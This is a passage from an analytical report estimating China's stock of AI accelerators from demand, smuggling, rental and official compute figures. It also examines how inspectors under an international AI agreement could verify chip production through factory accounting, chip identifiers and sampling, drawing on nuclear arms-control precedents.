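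The estimate for casual users doesn't fit the rate either. Corvino says 300 million people using 1,000 tokens a day need about 1,000 H100e, but at 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e, they would need about 15,600. Perhaps Corvino assumed that these users get a much lighter model.

### How many chips are idle

The final step, dividing by 20%, multiplies the estimate by five. Corvino based the 20% on conversations and other people's estimates, and gives a range of 10 to 30%. Published rates for Chinese facilities measure different things. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites a figure from the Chinese outlet TMTPost that AI computing centres used 32% of the card-hours they delivered in early 2024. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives a ministry figure of 71.4% for computing facilities of all kinds.

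The next table divides the same 558,000 H100e by each rate, then subtracts ChinaTalk's 1.94 million H100e of foreign computing power.

| Share of chips working | Total, H100e | Domestic remainder, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Corvino's low value) | 5.6 million | 3.6 million |
| 20% (Corvino's central value) | 2.8 million | 0.85 million |
| 30% (Corvino's high value) | 1.9 million | −0.1 million |
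| 32% (TMTPost) | 1.7 million | −0.2 million |
| 71.4% (ministry) | 0.8 million | −1.2 million |

A country can't have a negative number of chips, so some of the inputs behind the last three rows must be wrong. The ministry's rate is the least suitable of the five, because it covers ordinary servers and may measure occupied capacity rather than busy chips. The table also understates the uncertainty, since it holds the 558,000 fixed. Letting the 55% rate vary between 40 and 70%, as Corvino suggests, widens the range for the total from 1.9–5.6 million to about 1.6–7.2 million.

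Corvino also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already allows for inference chips that are idle between requests and training chips that are idle eight months a year. But Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, and counts training chips between runs as idle. The workloads use only about 271,000 H100e on average, 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training. If that is 20% of the chips, China has 1.4 million H100e, half of Corvino's total.

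### Why the agreement is weak evidence

The two totals are within 2% of each other, but their ranges are so wide that such a close match is mostly luck. If both methods are right on average and both ranges are 90% intervals with multiplicative errors, the totals would typically differ by about a third and would fall within 2% of each other only about one time in thirty. Zakaria suggests that the match may mean the work is on the right track, and it does make it less likely that one of the methods is wrong by a factor of five.

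The totals may not measure the same thing. Zakaria's includes 1.03 million H100e rented abroad, while Corvino calculates the share of "every chip China has ever purchased" that is working, which would exclude rented chips. Zakaria's total is 1.8 million without the rented chips, and Corvino's is 1.4 million without the second allowance for idle time. These corrected figures differ by about a third, as we would expect from two reasonable but rough estimates.

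### Smuggled and rented chips

The demand estimate at least gives a total that doesn't include a count of Huawei's chips. The remainder depends heavily on the smuggling estimate, because both the smuggled and the rented amounts are guesses based on partial evidence.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100e of Nvidia chips went missing or left legal channels by the end of 2025. Two cases account for about 250,000 of these. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 might not have gone to China.

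Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumes that a quarter of diverted chips are detected, as a median, with a plausible range of 10 to 80%. This gives about 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, and gives about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

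The next table puts Epoch AI's figures into the subtraction, using a total of 2.8 million and ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and rented chips.

| Smuggled chips, H100e | Domestic remainder, H100e |
|---|---|
| 290,000 (Epoch AI, low) | 1.02 million |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk, median) | 0.86 million |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI, median) | 0.65 million |
| 1.6 million (Epoch AI, high) | −0.29 million |

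This swing occurs only if the total is inferred from demand. In Zakaria's sum, an extra 100,000 smuggled H100e would raise the total by 100,000 and leave the domestic figure unchanged.

The smuggling estimates change quickly with the news. Zakaria's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro case became public and 312,000 afterwards. Zakaria and Epoch AI also both build on a study of 2024 smuggling by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which partly explains why their estimates roughly agree.

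Rented computing power is almost as large a problem. Zakaria starts from known projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, and from tender documents for data centres elsewhere, then applies a multiplier to allow for undiscovered rentals. With everything else at ChinaTalk's medians, moving from the low end of the resulting range to the high end cuts the remainder from 1.29 million to 0.09 million H100e. A total that covered only data centres inside China would avoid this problem.

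### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes such a total, which it calls "intelligent computing power". In January 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, put it at 1,590 exaflops (EFLOPS) for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. In April, Zhang put the total at 1,882 exaflops for the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

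Neither report gives the precision, which is the number of bits each number takes up. AI chips are much faster at low precision, so the same hardware can have several totals. The National Data Administration's annual report on digital China labels the 2025 figure of 1,590 as FP16, or 16-bit. The March figure is almost certainly 16-bit too, because it falls between the 2025 figure and June's 2,185, which Xinhua (2026) also labels FP16.

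An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one exaflop equals about 1,011 H100e.

| Date | Official total, EFLOPS | H100e, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 (implied by later growth) | 1,054 | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

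The June 2025 figure comes from *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025). The latest figure comes from *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026), which also reports growth of 146% in a year. The September 2025 figure follows from the latest figure and that growth rate.

Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed would give half as many H100e. The true total could also be lower if operators report Nvidia's advertised speeds, some of which are twice as high because they assume a shortcut called sparsity.

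Older figures don't belong in this series. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), intelligent computing made up 90 of the country's 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. Digital China Summit (2025) gives 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter of 2025. Most of this apparent eightfold rise in three months probably comes from a change of precision, since the data administration's report for 2024 labels the 280 as FP32 (32-bit). The 748 is also supposed to be 35% of the country's total. That share was probably calculated at a different precision from the amount, since together they imply a total of about 2,140 EFLOPS.

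Comparisons with supercomputers are even less reliable. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the ministry's total of 1,882 EFLOPS with China's machines on the Top500 list. That list ranks supercomputers by measured 64-bit speed, and owners choose whether to submit them. The ministry's total covers the whole country and uses 16-bit speeds, which are much higher, so most of the 6,000-fold gap need not come from hidden hardware.

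Coverage may have changed too. The official total rose by 536 EFLOPS between September and December 2025, about twice the rise in the quarter before or the quarter after. That is 542,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2025. Companies may have installed a backlog of chips at the end of the year, but officials may also have started counting facilities they had missed. The authorities directly monitor only part of the hardware. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026) reports a total of 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July, of which the national monitoring platform covered 1,450.

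The officials quoted in these reports did not say which chips made up the total. However, as part of a national census, a notice from Shanghai's economy and information technology commission required data-centre operators to report how many chips they had on 31 March 2025 and what share were domestic. Chinese officials may therefore already have the figure that outsiders are trying to estimate.

### Subtracting from the official total

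The official total for the end of 2025 is 1.61 million H100e, which presumably excludes chips rented abroad. Subtracting legal imports (0.46 million) and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips (0.66 million) leaves 0.49 million for Chinese designs, about half of Zakaria's direct count of 0.90 million. But companies have good reason not to report smuggled chips, and if the official total contains none, the remainder is 1.15 million. The direct count lies between these two figures, so the official total is compatible with it but does little to narrow the range of plausible values.

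The growth of the total is more useful, because most of the uncertain imports happened before 2026. From January to September 2026, the total rose by about 1.0 million H100e. Nvidia says its legal sales in China have fallen to zero, so this growth should consist mostly of domestic and smuggled chips. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, and operators reported all of it, smuggled chips would account for 360,000 H100e. Chips from all Chinese designers would therefore account for between 0.65 million H100e and, if none of the growth came from smuggled chips, 1.0 million. Three-quarters of Epoch AI's 2026 forecast for Huawei is 0.66 million, which is consistent with this range, although at the low end other designers would have contributed very little. Some of the chips installed early in 2026 were made in 2025, and better reporting would make the growth look larger than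 it was.

Even a correct remainder would not give the number of chips, since 0.86 million H100e could be 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs or 5.7 million T-Head chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e. One has about 1.55 million chips, many of them powerful and closely connected. The other has about 7 million, mostly weak, and cannot train the next generation of leading models.

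### Cluster announcements and electricity

Announcements of new computing clusters usually give a speed without naming the chip. In *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled*, the Beijing municipal government (2025) announced more than 10,000 petaflops and compared this to five million notebook computers. If the figure is for 16-bit operations, the cluster could hold about 12,500 of Huawei's 910Cs or about 68,000 of Nvidia's H20s.

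National counts of clusters are no more specific. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each in mid-2026. Together these must hold at least 520,000 accelerators, but any number of them could be foreign. Some cluster claims are also inflated. According to ChinaTalk, An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, told Chinese journalists that some companies advertise a "10,000-GPU cluster" when the processors are spread over several sites. Anyone who adds company claims to site claims could count those processors twice.

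Tender documents are much better evidence, because a buyer has to specify what it wants. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, published two tenders for more than 9,200 Ascend servers. Each server holds four to eight accelerators, so the tenders cover roughly 36,000 to 74,000 chips. But a tender comes before delivery, and private companies such as ByteDance don't have to publish theirs.

To cover more buyers, the Chinese magazine Caijing added up the investment plans of large internet companies, state telecoms operators and local governments. It estimated that China had installed 300,000 Huawei chips in 2024, well below SemiAnalysis's figure of 507,000 shipped that year. The spending data leave out ByteDance and Huawei itself, which may explain some of the difference.

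Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it does not show who made the chips inside. Contracted power is even less informative. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) puts the contracted scale of China Mobile's AI data centres at more than 7 gigawatts. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 7 gigawatts could run about 4.7 million 910Cs, or 3.7 million H100e. The official national total was 2.2 million H100e at the end of June, so much of the 7 gigawatts must be for equipment that is not yet running.

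### What model developers disclose

Many developers don't publish which chips they used. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It used a program to search each model's description, code and research paper for signs of particular chips, such as the names of Nvidia's or Huawei's software. For more than 40% of the models, the program found no sign of the hardware used to train them. Zhipu AI was the only well-known developer whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips.

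Developers other than Zhipu may also have used Ascend chips. According to press reports, DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this in its technical reports. Developers may avoid the subject because foreign chips could be smuggled, or because they don't want competitors to know their capacity. The search could also misidentify the chips' maker, since code that supports Nvidia's software may have run on other chips during training.

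Better disclosure would improve estimates of the mix of chips more than estimates of the total. A training report may give the type of chip and the hours used, but the developer may own many more chips than it used in that run. Most downloads also provide little information about inference, which uses most of the working chips in Corvino's estimate. DeepSeek reportedly runs V4 for its customers on Huawei's Ascend 950, but anyone can download the model and run it on other hardware.

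## Declarations and inspections under an international agreement

Outsiders have to estimate China's chip production because China is not required to report it. Under an agreement, a state would declare its chips and factories, and foreign inspectors would check the declaration. No such agreement exists, but several research groups have drafted one or described how it could work, mostly by adapting methods from nuclear arms control.

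*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. A state's own report would hardly be enough. A UN advisory brief (2025) similarly notes that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace outside verification.

### What the proposals ask for

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how inspectors could check a chip factory. Each state would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, and declare the machines that make them. Baker then considers how a state might make chips in secret.

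| Way of making undeclared chips | Checks that Baker suggests |
|---|---|
| Declared machines make more than the factory reports | Instruments on the machines, records of materials bought, monitoring of everything that leaves the site |
| A declared factory has undeclared machines | Inspections, comparison of the building with its plans, purchase records, monitoring of the gates |
| The whole factory is undeclared | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, short-notice inspections of suspicious sites |

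*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. That would not help much at SMIC, where the same 15 scanners could process from about 17,500 to 59,000 wafers a month. Inspectors inside the factory could make a better estimate by reading how many exposures each scanner has made. The paper also proposes examining chips midway through production to check for any required security features. The same examination would distinguish Ascend wafers from phone wafers, because a 910C die is nearly five times the size of Huawei's phone processor.

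*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys a wider set of methods. Chipmakers would register their factories and keep chain-of-custody records of every transfer and storage of a component. Inspectors would monitor the factories continuously, using cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. Scher and Thiergart rate this monitoring as highly feasible and ready in under a year. They are less confident about tracking raw materials, because the materials may not be specific enough to AI chips.

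*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry of chipmakers' production volumes, specifications and sales records. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), inspectors could enforce a maximum number of chips, while satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm that a factory had shut down.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Article VI of the treaty requires monitoring from the fabrication of logic and memory dies until the finished chips are installed in a declared data centre. If inspectors can't track a factory's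 output, the factory must stop making AI chips until they can. Any group of chips above 16 H100e, or about 20 Ascend 910Cs, must be in a declared facility. States update their registers at least every 90 days, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

The draft agreement fits China's factories less well than Taiwan's. It suggests starting with HBM, logic dies and inputs such as EUV lithography machines, but SMIC has no EUV machines. Inspectors would also recognise AI chips partly by their HBM, which the Ascend 950PR probably doesn't use. Scher and colleagues note China's emerging supply chain as a caveat but still consider monitoring feasible. Rules for SMIC would at least have to cover immersion scanners and large amounts of memory of any type.

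Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and find that six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include factory inspections. They believe states could control new production today because so few companies make advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. But the Chinese companies SMIC and CXMT are building a second supply chain that doesn't depend on most of those companies. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the main problem when a state makes its own chips.

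### Balancing a factory's books

None of these proposals works through the accounts of a chip factory, but the principle is simple. At each stage of production, everything that came in must have gone out, become scrap or stayed in stock:

*unaccounted for = opening stock + received − sent on − scrapped − closing stock*

| Stage | What comes in | What it should equal, after changes in stock | Independent evidence |
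|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer store | Blank wafers bought | Wafers started, plus those used for tests | Wafer suppliers' invoices |
| Production line | Wafers started | Wafers finished, plus wafers scrapped | Scanner exposure counts, purchases of light-sensitive resist |
| Die testing | Dies on the finished wafers | Good dies, plus failed dies | Retests of a random sample |
| Packaging | Good dies and memory stacks | The contents of working and failed packages | Memory makers' delivery records |
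| Shipment | Working packages | Chips registered and delivered | Data centres' inventories |

Inspectors have to count the wafers on the production line as well as those in storage. If a wafer spends three months on the line (an assumed figure), a line that starts 270,000 AI-chip wafers a year has about 67,500 unfinished ones at any moment. The count also has to cover every factory that handles the wafers. SemiAnalysis reports that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's factories, so inspectors who reconciled wafer counts at only one could miss wafers finished in the other.

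The accounts have to include phone wafers too, because wafer starts, as the OECD notes, are independent of the type of chip. A factory could report the right number of wafers but label some Ascend wafers as phone wafers. Each design needs its own set of masks, so inspectors could detect the mislabeling by comparing the masks each scanner used with the products in the accounts and examining a few wafers.

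Wafers and dies can be counted one by one, unlike the powders and liquids that nuclear inspectors often have to measure, which stick to pipes. An honest state's records should therefore balance almost exactly. A few wafers will break or go missing from the records, but a gap of thousands would need an explanation.

### How much a 1% gap could hide

Grunewald's forecast of 270,000 Ascend wafers a year implies about 37 good 910C dies per wafer. If inspectors couldn't account for 1% of the wafers, the missing 2,700 would hold about 100,000 good dies. Those are enough to assemble 50,000 chips, of which 40,000 would work at an 80% packaging yield.

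| Wafers unaccounted for | Good dies | Working two-die chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of 270,000, with 910C dies | 100,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.1% of 270,000, with 910C dies | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| 1% of 270,000, with 950 dies | 243,000 | 97,000 | 51,000 |
| 1% of 90,000, with 910C dies at an 18% yield | 13,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

A 1% error would be far smaller than that of any outside estimate, but it could still matter under a strict treaty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By their figures, 10,000 H100e would reach that limit in a little over a day, so 32,000 would need about nine hours. If the gap recurred every year, it would reach 200,000 working 910Cs after five years.

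A factory could hide good dies more easily by understating its yield than by hiding whole wafers. The 270,000 wafers hold 21.6 million dies, so a factory that reported a yield of 46% instead of 47% could hide 216,000 good dies with every wafer still accounted for. Inspectors therefore have to count the failed dies as well as the good ones. If the factory had replaced the hidden dies with worthless ones, about 1.9% of the dies reported as failed would be substitutes, and an inspector who examined 160 of those dies at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one substitute.

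Huawei can sell partly faulty dies as lower-grade chips, so the safest rule would be to count every die as usable until inspectors have seen it destroyed. The draft agreement takes this approach to broken chips.

Memory provides a separate check. Making 50,000 extra 910C packages would take 400,000 stacks of HBM. That is 6% of CXMT's 2026 output in Grunewald's forecast and almost 30% in Epoch AI's, so the state would have to falsify the memory maker's books by much more than 1%. The check is weak for the 950PR, because about 1% of CXMT's wafers could supply the memory for 250,000 chips of that model.

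### Identifiers and falsified records

A factory's operators could cheat by keeping two sets of books. Identifiers in the silicon would make this harder, because any chip that inspectors found would have to match an entry in the official set.

*TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, describes the ECID, a common type of chip identifier. The factory writes it into each die during wafer testing, before packaging, by permanently blowing tiny fuses. It typically records the die's production lot, wafer and position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip. If SMIC's dies have such identifiers, inspectors could trace each chip to one position on one declared wafer. A chip from a hidden wafer would have a missing, copied or unknown identifier.

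Baker describes a check, first suggested by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, that spares inspectors from reading every chip. They pick identifiers at random from a data centre's declared list and ask to see those chips. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To find chips that the state never declared, inspectors would have to take chips from the racks and look them up in the register. Neither check finds chips in a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

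The blogger also suggests that TSMC could protect old records by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from its whole list of chips. The hash would not reveal the list, but changing any entry later would produce a different hash. SMIC could do the same at almost no cost.

A hash can't show that a factory's records were true when it made them. For TSMC, nacicankaya considers early falsification a "somewhat contrived" threat, because someone would have had to hide chips before governments wanted them hidden. The threat is more realistic for SMIC, which works for Huawei under American sanctions and already has reasons to conceal some of its production.

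### Chips made before monitoring began

Even perfect monitoring of new chips would not account for those that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 4.5 million could not be traced to an owning company. They expect further work to reduce the untraced number to on the order of a million. At 40,000 chips a year, the 1% gap in the example above would take 25 years to reach a million. For an agreement that started soon, existing chips would therefore be a greater risk at first than small errors in counting new production.

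Scher and colleagues would begin with sales records from the previous few years, including Huawei's, and have inspectors check samples of them. For chips made at home, inspectors would also need to compare the sales with production logs, purchases of materials and deliveries of memory. Suppose that Huawei declares that it has made exactly 1 million 910Cs and that 80% of packages worked. The other records should then give roughly these figures:

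| Record | Expected figure |
|---|---|
| Packages assembled | 1.25 million |
| Logic dies used | 2.5 million |
| HBM stacks used | 10 million |
| Wafers, if all came from SMIC at 37 good dies each | 68,000 |
| Immersion exposures, at 54 per wafer | 3.6 million |

If the memory records instead showed 11 million stacks used, the extra million would be enough for 125,000 packages, so Huawei might have hidden 100,000 working chips. But it might also have hidden nothing and had a packaging yield of 73%, close to the 75% that CSIS's sources reported. Inspectors would need the failed packages or the original test results to tell which had happened, and they might never find out if Huawei had thrown both away.

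Records held abroad would be the hardest for China to alter. Samsung knows how much memory it sold, and Japanese companies know how much immersion resist they shipped. ASML's engineers have serviced many of the scanners. TSMC should be able to list the 2 to 2.9 million Ascend dies it made, perhaps with an identifier for each. Inspectors could then match that part of Huawei's old stock die by die, but they would have no such outside list for the dies SMIC made.

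Nuclear history suggests how well such reconstructions work. In 1996 the United States published an account of its plutonium since the Second World War. The country had acquired 111.4 tonnes but could not account for 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5%, probably mostly because of errors in measurement and record-keeping. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so the gap was equivalent to about 350 bombs. A 2.5% gap in the 1.31 million Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 would be about 33,000 chips.

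After dismantling its six nuclear weapons, South Africa let the IAEA examine its records, and the agency found that the country's past production of enriched uranium was consistent with what it had declared. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium it had left out.

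Researchers have since developed ways to estimate past production from physical traces, a field called nuclear archaeology. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) cites methods based on waste from reprocessing and on the graphite inside reactors. The graphite method works because the neutrons that produce plutonium also change trace elements in the graphite, which stays in place for decades. Chip factories leave no physical trace that is as durable. A scanner's exposure counters and worn parts show some evidence of past use, but the factory can replace the parts or sell the machine.

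Old chips lose importance faster than old plutonium. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, and a state that hid 100,000 of them in 2026 would have a weaker stockpile by 2031. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, so ageing chips could stay useful for longer than their speed suggests.

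### Objections to inspection

Chipmakers have good reason to keep foreign inspectors out. SMIC's way of making 7nm-class chips without EUV machines is among its most valuable secrets, and some of the inspectors would come from the country that is trying to limit its progress. Wasil and colleagues reply that inspectors could have only enough access to check compliance. Baker points out that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all of them disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

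Inspectors could also stay outside the building. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them. This would work much less well for chips. The 100,000 dies from the example above have a volume of about 50 litres and weigh 120 kg, so a few people could carry them out in bags. Gate checks would have to be combined with counts inside the factory.

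Military chips raise a more serious problem if SMIC makes them on the same lines. China would probably insist on keeping these wafers away from inspectors, but even a small exemption could hide many AI chips. If the exemption covered 2% of the 720,000 advanced wafers a year that Grunewald assumes, and SMIC secretly used all of them for the 910C, they would yield about 213,000 working chips, five times the 1% gap.

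The draft agreement partly addresses this problem for data centres by allowing more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. A factory could follow a similar rule. For example, inspectors might see only a blurred image of each military wafer, which would show the size of the dies but not their circuits. China could also move its AI chips to a separate production line, but it would lose some of the flexibility SMIC now has.

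A more basic objection is that China would sign and then cheat. NIPP (2026), an American security policy think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control for this reason. It expects American companies to obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. It compares this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet arms control.

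This is a strong argument against relying on promises, but a weaker one against an agreement with inspections. In Baker's review of nuclear agreements, the strongest widely used system of each type had no known major failures. No state is known to have diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's full safeguards. Inspections worked much less well for undeclared sites. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections because the early system concentrated on declared facilities. If the nuclear record is a guide, a state would be more likely to get away with building a secret factory than with diverting chips from a monitored one.

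Detection can also be slow. The United States accused Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile. Baker thinks this was still early enough to prevent a substantial strategic advantage, but many AI chips would be close to the end of their useful lives after five years.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work to find secret sites. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A secret production line would need engineers, testers and packaging staff, any of whom might talk, though doing so could be very dangerous in an authoritarian state.

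A state can also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Other countries could then respond without proving that hidden chips exist. The draft agreement would cut non-members off from chips and chipmaking machines, and sanctions could follow. But China would lose less from such a ban than most countries because it can already make its own chips, and its domestic scanners would weaken the threat further.

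### Outside estimates as a check on declarations

Outside estimates are too rough to detect a 1% gap, but they could expose a large lie. If China declared that Huawei had made only 100,000 Ascends in 2025, inspectors could point to Xu's count of SuperPods that September, which implies about 115,000 910Cs if every system had its full set of chips. A declaration of 600,000 would be harder to challenge because it falls well within the range of published estimates.

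Equipment records now give only a loose ceiling on output, but they would be much more useful if inspectors could compare them with a declaration. Inspectors could check ASML's list of serial numbers against the declared machines and ask to see each one. They would notice if six immersion scanners were missing, which is enough for an undeclared plant starting 10,000 wafers a month. For scanners made in China, they would need a similar list from the manufacturer, and that list would be easier to falsify.

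Foreign laboratories could also keep buying Ascend chips on the open market and check their identifiers against the register. If one chip in ten came from undeclared production, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one undeclared chip. This test doesn't require China's permission, but a state hiding chips for its own use would be unlikely to let them reach the market.

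Intelligence would probably matter more than any of these checks in finding a secret factory. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq the inspectors had special powers after the Gulf War. The IAEA did not find any of the sites mainly through its ordinary procedures, but it could test what governments said about them. For example, Syria claimed that some suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but according to the shipping documents it was for filtering acid.
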